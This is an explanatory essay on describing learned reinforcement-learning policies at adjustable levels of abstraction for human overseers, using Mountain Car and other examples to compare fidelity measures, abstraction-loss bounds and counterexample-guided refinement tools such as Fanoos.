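# Explanations of learned policies at adjustable levels of abstraction

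## Learned policies, overseers and levels of description

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Engineers write some policies by hand. Others are learned through training and stored in the parameters of a neural network, such as one that steers a robot or a language model that carries out tasks as an agent. People cannot simply read the rule from those parameters. An overseer, the person who has to predict what the policy will do, approve it, correct it or stop it, therefore needs a description simpler than the policy itself.

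Any description of a learned policy is an abstraction, because it treats different situations, or different internal states of a network, as the same. The coarser the description, the more it groups together. Researchers have built tools that let an overseer adjust the level of detail by splitting an abstraction into finer parts (refinement) or merging parts (coarsening). Much of this work belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or a single action. Researchers have not settled whether overseers should control the level of detail themselves, or how much accuracy is worth giving up for a description that people can use.

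### A car in a valley

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Mountain Car, a practice problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis, is a simple example. A car at the bottom of a valley must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak for the climb. It must first back up the left slope, then use the speed it gains rolling down to climb the right one.

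Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a common software library, describes the car's situation at any moment, its state, with two numbers: position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07, where a minus sign means leftward). The agent has three actions: accelerate left (0), do nothing (1) and accelerate right (2). Each time step changes the state like this:

new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

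new position = position + new velocity

The 0.001 is the strength of the engine and the 0.0025 is the strength of gravity, so on the steepest stretch gravity pulls two and a half times as hard as the engine can push. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal at position 0.5 or 200 steps have passed, so a car that reaches the goal sooner earns a higher total.

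The value function gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Most versions shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 1, a state 100 steps from the flag has a value of −100. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) sets γ to 0.985, which gives the same state a value of about −52. The value function offers one way to group states when describing a policy. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way in CAPS, a tool that draws policies as diagrams, including policies for Mountain Car.

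The shortest description of a good Mountain Car policy is one sentence: push the car in the direction it is already moving. Hein and colleagues found that a formula consisting only of the velocity gets the car up the hill, at least in their simulator, where the goal is at position 0.6 and the push can have any strength. More complex formulas got there in fewer steps. The velocity formula scores 1 on their complexity scale, and the neural network they trained for comparison would score 1,581.

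The other extreme is to list the exact action for each position and velocity. Both numbers vary continuously, so no list can be complete, and researchers divide the range of states into small cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a 500 × 500 grid, or 250,000 cells. *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) divides the range of each number into 1,000 parts, which gives a million cells, to compute a nearly optimal policy. A table of that size is about as exact as anyone could want, but it is too long for a person to read.

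A description from the middle of this range can be used to check the one-sentence version. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) describes a Mountain Car policy as 28 regions, each with a centre point and a short formula for the push, where +1 is full right and −1 is full left. Evaluating each formula at its centre takes a few minutes. The car is moving at 25 of the centres, and the one-sentence description gets the direction of the push right at 22 of them. The three misses are furthest up the left slope, at positions −0.788, −0.815 and −0.854. There the car is still rolling left, but the policy already pushes right to brake it because it has backed up far enough.

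A few rules take care of this:

- If the car is moving right, it accelerates right.
- If it is moving left or standing still at a position above −0.77, it accelerates left.
- If it is moving left or standing still at a position below −0.77, it accelerates right.

These rules match the direction of the push at all 28 centres but leave out its strength. One refinement turned the single sentence into these rules by splitting the abstract state "not moving right" into two. An abstract state is a group of situations that the description treats alike.

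More rules do not always mean more detail. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) presents a method for evolving rule lists in which the user fixes the number of rules, and it prints a list of five for Mountain Car. The first rule is to accelerate right whenever the velocity is above 0. The third applies only when the car is near the flag and moving left at top speed, which cannot happen if it starts in the valley. The fifth can never apply, because it requires a position that is neither above 0.30 nor below 0.60. The other two rules both mean "accelerate left". The five rules therefore amount to accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, and to the left from standstill. Fixing the number of rules limits only the length of the list, so an overseer who asks for five rules may get the content of one or two.

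### Three meanings of "more abstract"

People who ask for a more abstract description may want fewer and larger groups of states, vaguer words, or a weaker guarantee. In the table, each sentence after the first changes only one of these.

| Change | Description |
|---|---|
| None | At velocities below 0 and positions above −0.77, the car always accelerates left. |
| Larger group | At velocities below 0, the car always accelerates left. |
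| Vaguer words | When the car is rolling left and is not yet high up, it always accelerates left. |
| Weaker guarantee | At velocities below 0 and positions above −0.77, the car usually accelerates left. |

Larger groups permanently lose distinctions between states. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy that sees only the groups cannot tell apart two states in the same group. An overseer who sees only the groups cannot do so either. Vaguer words can leave the groups unchanged but hide their boundaries. For example, "high up" may well stand for "below −0.77" inside the tool, but the reader does not know that.

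*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) describes a program that answers questions about a trained system at a level of abstraction the user can change. In the paper's driving examples, it may be critical to know that a car always avoids collisions, but enough to know that it usually drives slowly when its battery is low. "Always" allows no exceptions, so it requires an argument that covers every state the claim applies to, while a decent sample of runs is enough to support "usually".

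A writer can choose groups, words and guarantee separately, but not every combination will be true of a given policy. At the 28 centres, the sentence with the larger group is false because the car brakes at the top of the left slope. The writer can correct it by splitting the group again, or by keeping the group and adding "usually", since the sentence holds at six of the nine centres where the car is moving left. Both versions are true, but an overseer who needs to know about the braking learns of it only from the split.

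Tools often change two of these things at once. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mountain Car network using two to seven levels for each feature, starting with "low" and "high". Each extra level adds a word and a border between groups. Going from two levels to five lengthened the description from 7.9 conditions to 15.7 on average, and raised the share of actions it matched from 87.9 to 91.6 percent. At seven levels the share fell to 89.0 percent. So a finer description does not always have higher fidelity, meaning a closer match to what the policy does. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports something similar for decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the state. Among trees of depth 2 to 9 trained to imitate a Mountain Car network,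 the deeper ones did not always imitate it better.

Bayani and Mitsch leave abstractness undefined and assume only a partial order, in which some descriptions are more abstract than others and some pairs have no ranking. That seems right for the table, where the sentence with vaguer words and the sentence with the weaker guarantee are both more abstract than the first sentence, but neither is more abstract than the other.

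### What an overseer needs a description for

How much detail an explanation needs depends on the task. Someone who only has to predict the next action can usually rely on the one-sentence explanation, which gave the right direction at 22 of the 25 centres. It is easy to remember and quick to apply, and a wrong guess about a toy car does no harm.

Approving a policy before use is harder, because the question covers every starting position rather than one run. Suppose an official must certify that the car reaches the flag within 200 steps from anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4. Knowing that it usually does is not enough. The explanation can still use large groups, as long as its claim about each group holds without exception.

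An overseer looking for a fault mostly needs small groups. If a car keeps turning round too early on the left slope and then falls short of the flag, the mistake is in what it does near one position and velocity. That mistake could show up in the formulas for the regions near −0.77, but not in the one-sentence description.

An overseer may also have to decide whether to intervene while the car is moving. Liu and colleagues remark that a person who has seen only a picture of the valley and the task might think the car should accelerate right until it reaches the flag. If that person had a stop button, they would press it when the car backed up the left slope, even though the policy was working. A short description that included the backing up would prevent this if the overseer had it in advance. A million-cell table contains the same fact but would be too large to use in the moment.

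### The case for adjustable detail, and a worry

Bayani and Mitsch argue that a tool that produces only one kind of description will fail some of its users, because different jobs need different descriptions. They compare this to using a microscope, where people switch between low and high magnification to find what they are looking for, and say people should be able to do the same with a learned system. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may ask what the car does when it detects a person ahead, and will want an answer in broad kinds of behaviour, such as that it brakes if it is going slowly enough and swerves sharply if it is going too fast to brake. An engineer checking the actuators (the parts that turn commands into motion) may want to specify the scene precisely and get back the exact motor commands.

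Bayani and Mitsch argue that the right level of description depends on the situation and the goal as well as on the person's background, so passengers and engineers will each need several levels rather than one fixed description. An engineer, for example, may well want the passenger's description first, to find out that the swerving needs examining. This argument rests on plausible cases, though, and experiments would have to test whether people judge policies better when they can change the level.

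The microscope comparison also makes coarse descriptions seem more reliable than they are. Low magnification only makes the specimen look smaller, whereas a coarse description of a policy can be false, and its false parts read as smoothly as its true ones. The main worry about simpler views is that they may reassure overseers without informing them.

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, recorded the actions of a network trained on Mountain Car and fitted a few rules to them. The rules use two curved boundaries to divide the states into three areas, one for each action. They choose a different action from the network in about 8.1 percent of states, but when they control the car themselves, it still reaches the flag in 99.8 percent of episodes. That success rate shows that the rules are a good way to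 drive, and an overseer who takes it as evidence of understanding the network is mistaken. The mismatches come from one corner, where the car is on the left and moving left and the network's three actions are intermixed. The car backs up there, and a newcomer needs an explanation of this behaviour most.

But Dhebar and colleagues infer from results like these that some of the network's choices hardly matter for the task. If so, a description that gets those choices wrong loses little. I think this is hard to dispute when the overseer cares only whether the car arrives.

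The same rules become a problem when someone uses them for another purpose, such as working out how hard the network uses the engine on the way up the left slope, because that question is entirely about the neglected choices.

Readers can also misinterpret explanations. Terra and colleagues point out that people may treat a described pattern as a rule that the same action follows whenever the condition holds. That assumption would sometimes fail in their two-level description of Mountain Car, where an average of 2.8 conditions appeared under more than one action. They also cite earlier work in which text explanations led people to rely too much on an AI system. Liu and colleagues report that 68.2 percent of users grew more confident in their understanding after seeing answers to "what if" questions about an agent, but confidence can rise even when understanding does not.

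Adjustable detail is only a partial remedy. An overseer who doubts a coarse description can ask for a finer one, but the coarse description may give them no reason to doubt it. For example, "Push the way the car is already moving" doesn't mention the exceptions at the top of the left slope, so an overseer who is satisfied with it has no reason to look there.

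## Measuring what a simpler description loses

An overseer may be more willing to question a coarse description if it comes with a measure of its accuracy, such as "right at 22 of 25 centres". Researchers have proposed several such measures for different kinds of loss, and a description can do well on one and badly on another.

### Counting matching actions

The most direct measure of fidelity is the share of test situations in which the description gives the action that the policy takes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies it to decision trees that imitate a team of agents:

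fidelity = number of matching actions ÷ number of test situations

The test covers 20,000 situations not used to build the trees. Liu and colleagues compute the same share for CAPS by running the agent for about 2,000 steps.

A high share of matching actions can be easy to get. If a policy accelerates right 95 percent of the time, the description "it always accelerates right" scores 95 percent, so a reader needs to know how well a constant guess would do. The share also counts every mismatch equally, whether the choice is trivial or could lead to a crash.

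When actions are numbers, such as the strength of a push, a simpler description rarely matches the policy's action exactly. *ORCAID* (2026), which presents a method for turning such policies into rules, instead averages the squared difference between the policy's action and the rules' action. It separately reports the size of the rule set and the reward the rules earn relative to the original policy.

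Reward needs to be measured separately because a stand-in can do the task well without matching the policy, as the Mountain Car rules of Dhebar and colleagues did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree imitates a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it switched rapidly between a few fixed forces, while the network adjusted its force smoothly.

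*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports simple stand-ins that closely matched a neural network's outputs but lacked the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several did substantially worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

Fidelity scores also depend on where the test situations come from. A tree trained only on situations the policy reaches may go wrong when it controls the agent, because one mistake can lead to a situation outside its training data, where it makes more mistakes. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this problem by collecting situations from runs of both the policy and the tree. An overseer who only wants to predict the real policy can mostly ignore how the tree would control the agent, but still needs test situations like those the policy will encounter in use.

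### Looking inside a group

Entropy measures how mixed the policy's actions are within one abstract state. If the policy takes action i in a share pᵢ of the situations in the group, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The group "moving left" in the Mountain Car example contains nine centres. The policy pushes left at six of them and right at three, so the group's entropy is H = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits. An even split between two actions would give 1 bit. Dividing the group at position −0.77 produces two groups, each with a single push direction and an entropy of 0. A group with high entropy may therefore be worth splitting.

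Dividing situations into finer groups does not always lower the entropy. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every situation has an entropy of 1 bit however finely the situations are divided. If the policy is deterministic, groups of one situation each always have zero entropy, so choosing groups by entropy alone favours ever finer splitting. Entropy also depends only on how common the exceptions are, not on their consequences.

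The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) compare two states by the largest difference in Q over all actions. The abstraction error of a grouping is the largest such difference between any two states in the same group, and they use this error to choose concepts for a policy.

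This measure can disagree with entropy in both directions. A car moving right at the bottom of the valley and one moving right just short of the flag both accelerate right, so a group containing only these two has zero entropy. Their action values may still differ a lot, because the second car is much closer to finishing. In another group, left and right might be worth 5.01 and 5.00 in one state, and 5.00 and 5.01 in the other. The largest difference is only 0.01, but a policy that picks the better action goes left in the first state and right in the second, so the entropy is 1 bit. Action values are also usually estimates, and if each may be off by 0.1, the difference between two of them may be off by 0.2.

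A sound description leaves out no behaviour of the kind in question, though it may include behaviour that never occurs. For the nine leftward centres, "the car pushes left or right" is sound, but "the car pushes left" is not. Soundness is of little use unless the description also rules something out, since "the car takes one of its three actions" is sound for every Mountain Car policy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which a simple stand-in must give the same output as the original for every input in a chosen domain. A score from a sample cannot establish that the two agree on every input.

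Strict standards for labels can leave an overseer with no description of a group of states. Liu and colleagues compare CAPS with an earlier method that labels a group only with predicates that hold in every state, so a single exception removes a predicate. They show labels for three groups from a pole-balancing task, and the earlier method produced none for one of them. CAPS keeps any predicate that holds in a large enough share of the group, which makes it more likely to produce a label but doesn't guarantee that the label is true of every state.

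### Counting nodes, rules and bits

Researchers usually measure simplicity by counting the nodes in a graph or tree, the rules in a list, or the concepts a policy uses. These counts are easy to compute and reproduce, but they only loosely track how well people can understand a policy. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* contain about 1,800 questions each at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A person can follow the 15 questions that lead to one action, but is unlikely to read all 1,800. Depth is therefore a better measure of the effort needed to check one decision than the number of nodes, which better reflects the effort needed to understand the whole policy.

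Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that the field has no clear metric for interpretability, so claims about it depend on the researcher's definition. They also found that no single type of policy gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task.

Measuring description length in bits makes different formats comparable. Naming one of the 28 Mountain Car regions takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits, and naming one of 250,000 grid cells takes about 17.9. *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) compresses Mountain Car into 20 abstract states, so naming one takes about 4.3 bits. The average can be lower if the car spends most of its time in a few regions or states, because common ones can have shorter codes.

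Those figures count the bits needed to say where the car is. Writing out the policy takes far more, about 396,000 bits for a table that lists one of three actions for each of 250,000 cells. Neither number measures whether a person can understand the groups.

### What acting on groups can cost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a paper first published in 2016, prove a limit on the cost of lumping states together. Suppose that any two states in the same group have optimal action values within ε of each other, for every action. An agent then works out the best policy it can for the groups and uses it in the real task. From any starting state, it loses at most

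2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy, where γ is the discount factor. The proof has three steps:

1. Treating a group as one state adds an error of up to ε to an action value. The same happens at later steps, but discounting shrinks those errors, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may underrate the best action by that amount and overrate a worse one by the same amount. Choosing the worse action once therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
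3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs divides by 1 − γ again.

Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no agent can lose more than 10. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.2/0.01 = 20, which tells us nothing new. The formula gives less than 10 only when ε is below 0.05, so the action values of lumped states must agree to within half a percent of the highest possible value for the guarantee to rule anything out.

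The requirement gets stricter as later rewards count for more:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss when ε = 0.01 | Bound is informative when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested their groupings on five small tasks with γ = 0.95. In one, a 40-cell grid where moving up is always best, all the cells in a row have the same action values, so merging the 40 cells into 10 groups loses no performance. In a random task with 100 states, no two states had identical values, and performance declined smoothly as ε grew.

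In Taxi, by contrast, where the agent must deliver passengers, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states without changing performance, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task's single goal, since the agent earns nothing once the grouping hides a distinction it needs to reach that goal. An overseer who coarsens a description of such a task step by step may see no gradual decline in performance to warn them of the drop.

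Later work has looked for better guarantees. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is a distance between the behaviour of two states, not a gap between their optimal action values. This bound would be 2 rather than 20 in the example above, but the two figures are not directly comparable because ε is defined differently. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds the loss within one episode and shows that its bound is tight up to a constant factor. Raman and colleagues restate the 2016 result and consider it difficult to tighten.

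The loss discussed so far comes from acting on an abstraction. An overseer usually wants instead to predict what an existing policy, perhaps a poor one, will do. Suppose a self-driving car brakes needlessly whenever a shadow crosses the road. Shadows don't affect the best way to drive, so a grouping that ignores them can have ε = 0 and a guaranteed loss of zero, but a description based on that grouping would leave out the braking.

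### Paying for detail

Choosing a level of abstraction can be treated as an optimisation problem in which every extra distinction has a price. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, study an agent that learns from an expert's example. They look for groupings that keep little information about the state while still supporting good performance. Their method builds on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how few bits a message needs when the receiver can tolerate some error. In outline, the method minimises

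information kept + β × performance lost

Increasing β gives errors more weight relative to information, so the groups go from coarse to fine. Varying β traces a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two. Liu and colleagues score candidate CAPS graphs with a similar sum that includes a penalty for every node.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) describes a method that changes β while the agent learns. The agent starts with a coarse version of its task. Its performance is then limited by learning error, because it has not fully solved the coarse version, and by abstraction error, because the coarse version differs from the real task. Refinement begins when the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since further practice at that level would gain little.

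Rosas measured how much detail remained when the policy first reached optimal performance. The abstraction kept an effective 32 percent of the state-action combinations in a four-room navigation task, 16 percent in Taxi, and 13 percent in a task where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. Merging only exactly equivalent states saved nothing in any of the three. Rosas explains that exact methods preserve every value, while a policy can remain optimal despite errors that never change its choices. Most of the savings came from grouping actions in Taxi and from grouping states in the four-room task.

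Changing the level of detail may confuse an overseer who expects finer groups to be subdivisions of coarser ones, because Rosas's groups need not be. They are also soft, meaning that a state can belong to several groups with different probabilities. Where people need fixed groups to interpret, Rosas suggests limiting the number of groups directly and reducing it step by step.

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, put a price λ on each abstract state and maximise

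performance − λ × number of abstract states

The program divides a map into squares and can split any square into four. It keeps a split if the estimated gain in performance outweighs a penalty for the three extra squares, and otherwise merges them again. The squares end up small near the goal, around obstacles and in narrow corridors, and large in open areas. In one maze with 256 cells, a penalty of 10 left 34 abstract states and a penalty of 5 left 55. At the higher penalty, the program ignored two narrow corridors that it used at the lower one, and took a worse route.

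Guan and colleagues also plot the number of abstract states against the success rate. The agent reached 99 percent success well before the map was fully refined, but abstractions with fewer than a fifth of the original number of states stayed below 60 percent. Such a plot helps an engineer decide how much success to give up for a simpler abstraction. It is less useful to an overseer who cares about one corridor, because the program evaluates the corridor only by how much it improves average performance.

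### A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 steps

Averages are least informative about rare events. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a dangerous action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the action never occurs in a 2,000-step test is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 percent. A description that omits the action but gets everything else right scores 100 percent on a test without the action, and about 99.9 percent in the long run.

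A longer test will probably include the rare dangerous action, but omitting that action still barely lowers a description's score. In 20,000 steps the action should occur about 20 times, so a description that omits it scores about 99.9 percent. A description that includes it but makes harmless mistakes in 0.5 percent of steps scores 99.5 percent and looks worse.

Real steps are rarely independent, which makes dangerous actions harder to detect. If these actions come in runs of ten, about once every 10,000 steps, the overall rate is still one in 1,000, but a 2,000-step test misses them about 82 percent of the time. The data used to build a description can miss them too. CAPS draws its graphs from at most 500 steps, and even if steps were independent, a sample of 500 would lack the dangerous action about 61 percent of the time.

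The other measures give different results. Suppose a description groups 1,000 equally common situations. The robot stops in 999 of them and drives on in the last, where driving on causes a collision. Driving on is worth 8 in each of the 999 situations and 0 in the last.

| Measure | Result for "the robot stops" |
|---|---|
| Share of matching actions | 99.9% |
| Entropy within the group | 0.011 bits, close to the minimum of 0 |
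| Largest difference in action values | At least 8 |
| Soundness | Fails |

The maximum loss in action value reveals when a simpler description omits a dangerous exception, because the maximum does not shrink when the exception is rare. This works only if the data include the dangerous situation and its estimated action values are roughly right.

One remedy is to weight each situation by how much a mistake there matters. If a mistake about the dangerous situation counts 100 times as much as any other, the description's score falls from 99.9 percent to 999/1,099, or 90.9 percent. The weights could come from the gap between the best and worst action values in each situation. Liu and colleagues use that gap to find a deterministic policy's critical states, where the choice of action matters most. If the policy instead assigns probabilities to actions, they look for states where one action is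 far more likely than the rest. CAPS marks the most critical tenth of its abstract states in red.

Both signals come from the agent's own training. If the robot never learned in training that driving on is dangerous, its estimated values may show no gap there. A policy can also strongly favour one action even when the choice doesn't matter. These methods are therefore better at finding dangers the agent has learned to avoid than dangers it hasn't learned about, which are probably the ones an overseer most needs to find.

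Overseers can partly fill this gap by listing dangerous situations, starting the agent in each one, and reporting fidelity there separately. Waiting for the robot's dangerous situation to occur 100 times would take about 100,000 steps, while setting it up deliberately takes 100 short trials. This helps only with dangers that someone has thought of.

### Situations unlike the test

Even a large and well-weighted test covers only some kinds of situation. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens in other situations. They trained small language models to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the models' attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier symbols, by compressing the vectors that control it to as few as four dimensions.

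On bracket patterns from training, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100 percent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones that the model needed for new patterns.

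Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, and would have led someone who studied only the simplified model to overestimate the original. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the earlier symbol with the highest attention score. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

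Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that complete computer code. In a model trained on Java, simplifying one component that appears to copy earlier words cut agreement with the original model to 75 percent on repeated words in Java, and to as low as 61 percent in languages the model had not seen. Predictions of spaces and common keywords suffered less, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying several at once could widen the gaps.

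The same concern now applies to large language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that many published findings about their internals come from a more readable network that stands in for part of the model, so the findings can be trusted only to the extent that the stand-in matches the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a stand-in may contain features and mechanisms that the original lacks. A mechanism missing from the stand-in may also still exist in the original.

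Both papers suggest remedies that go beyond sample scores. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests testing whether the two networks' internal parts play matching causal roles, and looking for theorems that limit how far their internal computations can differ.

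In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on simple tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. The rules gave different answers only on new kinds of input, so accuracy on familiar data could not distinguish them. Attention patterns on the familiar data still predicted which rule a model would follow. When Li and colleagues disabled the parts of the models that produced these patterns, they found that some had been working against the predicted rule. An overseer could use such a pattern to forecast what a model will do, but would be wrong to assume that the pattern causes the behaviour.

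## Refining a description on request, with guarantees

Engineers who check programs and computer chips cannot rely on samples of test runs, which can miss a rare sequence of events that causes a failure. One of their methods, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts from a coarse description, tries to prove a claim about it, and adds detail only where the proof fails. Researchers have since adapted it to neural networks, including some that control machines.

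### Splitting where a proof fails

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automates refinement. To illustrate the method, suppose a policy drives a robot between six waypoints. The robot starts at waypoint 1 and loops 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. From waypoint 4 it would go 4 → 5 → 6, where 6 is the top of a staircase. An overseer wants proof that the robot never reaches the stairs from its starting point.

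1. **Abstract.** Put waypoints 1 and 2 into a group (the lobby), 3, 4 and 5 into another (the corridor), and 6 into a third (the stairs). One group leads to another if any waypoint in it does.
2. **Check.** The groups allow the route lobby → corridor → stairs. This route is a counterexample to the claim.
3. **Test the counterexample.** The robot enters the corridor only at waypoint 3, and only waypoint 5 leads to the stairs. No waypoint does both, so the real robot cannot take this route. Clarke and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious.
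4. **Split.** Divide the corridor so that 3 and 5 are in different groups.
5. **Repeat** until the proof succeeds or a counterexample turns out to be real.

Waypoint 4 could go with either 3 or 5. If it joins 5, no route leads from the lobby to the stairs, and the proof is complete with four groups. If it joins 3, the groups allow a new spurious route from the lobby through 3 and 4 to 5 and then the stairs, so the method has to split again and ends with five groups. In the terms of *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010), waypoint 3 is a dead-end state, 5 is a bad state and 4 is an isolated state.

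The proof applies to the real robot because the groups allow every move the robot can make, along with some it cannot. If no route through the groups reaches the stairs, no real route does. The lobby group is never split, because the difference between waypoints 1 and 2 doesn't affect whether the robot can reach the stairs. A different question might require separating waypoints 1 and 2 but not 3 and 5.

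Clarke and colleagues use a traffic light as an example. Merging green and yellow into "go" makes it look as if the light could stay on "go" forever, because green leads to yellow and both are now the same state. The real light always returns to red. Splitting "go" removes the error, but here it also restores the full model, so the number of states is no longer reduced.

The savings appear in larger systems. Clarke and colleagues choose the starting groups from the conditions in the program. If two variables can each be 0, 1 or 2, there are nine combinations, but a program that tests only whether they are equal, whether the first is smaller and whether the second is 2 needs five groups. They also prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their implementation uses a faster approximate method, so the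 final groups may be finer than the proof requires.

Two existing checking programs could not handle a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables. The new method simplified 144 of the variables, refined the result three times and found a subtle error in the design.

Refinement is harder when the method is extended to Markov decision processes, where an action can have several possible results. A single spurious counterexample may then require splitting several groups at once, according to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008).

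The method also needs to know which states can follow each state. A chip design contains this information, but a learned policy determines only the action, and the next state also depends on the environment.

### Questions to a controller

Bayani and Mitsch borrow the idea for Fanoos, the program behind their microscope comparison. Someone first supplies a range for each input and a library of predicates, such as "the second pole's angle is high". The user can then ask three types of question:

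| Question | What the answer lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | Inputs that could lead to the behaviour | When do you move slowly or steer left? |
| What do you do when …? | Possible outputs for the inputs named | What do you do when moving towards the target? |
| What are the circumstances in which …? | Combinations of inputs and outputs | What are the circumstances in which you are near the target and steer close to the centre? |

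Each type of question has a "usually" version. For questions without "usually", Fanoos uses a logic solver, which can check a statement for every point in a range, so the answer covers every case. For "usually" questions, it draws random inputs instead. This avoids exceptions that are possible in theory but almost never occur, such as one exact value among infinitely many.

However, "usually" has a much weaker meaning in Fanoos than in ordinary speech. Fanoos keeps a region if the condition holds for at least one of the random inputs, so an answer can include behaviour that is rare in that region. It also samples inputs evenly, although some situations occur far more often than others when a controller is in use.

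To find the relevant situations, Fanoos divides the inputs into boxes. A box gives every input a range, for example a cart position between 0 and 0.5 and a speed between −0.4 and 0. Fanoos calculates what the network could output for anything in the box, one neuron at a time. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. To get the lowest possible sum, the program uses the bottom of the range for inputs with positive weights and the top for inputs with negative weights. For the highest sum, it does the opposite. The resulting ranges become the inputs of the next layer.

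The result covers every possible output but is often too wide. Suppose one neuron outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds them. The true total is always 1. If x lies between 0 and 1, each neuron's range is 0 to 1, and adding the ranges gives 0 to 2, because adding them this way doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x. Splitting the box in half narrows the total to between 0.5 and 1.5 in each half. If the user asks about outputs above 1.8, the program cannot exclude the box as a whole, but it can exclude each half.

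Fanoos begins by halving the range of every input. It discards boxes that cannot match the question and splits the others across their longest side, measured as a fraction of that input's full range. Most splits produce two boxes, but one in five, chosen at random, produces three. Splitting stops when the longest side falls to a limit the user sets at the start, such as an eighth of the full range. Clarke and colleagues stop at the first real counterexample, but Fanoos continues because its user wants all the relevant situations.

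The program then describes the boxes in words. For each box, it looks for predicates that hold everywhere inside, preferring those that stop holding just outside. If none fits, it usually writes out the numerical ranges. It then picks predicates greedily, each time taking the one that fills the most gaps in the boxes' descriptions, and afterward removes any that the others make unnecessary. The answer is a list of alternatives, each with two weights, the share of the boxes' total volume that it covers and the share that it alone covers.

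In one session, Bayani and Mitsch used Fanoos to examine a controller that balances a jointed pole on a cart. They asked when the controller usually outputs a low torque while estimating that its state has a high value. Fanoos gave six alternatives. The first, "the cart's position is near normal", covered 61 percent of the volume, including 46 percent that no other alternative covered.

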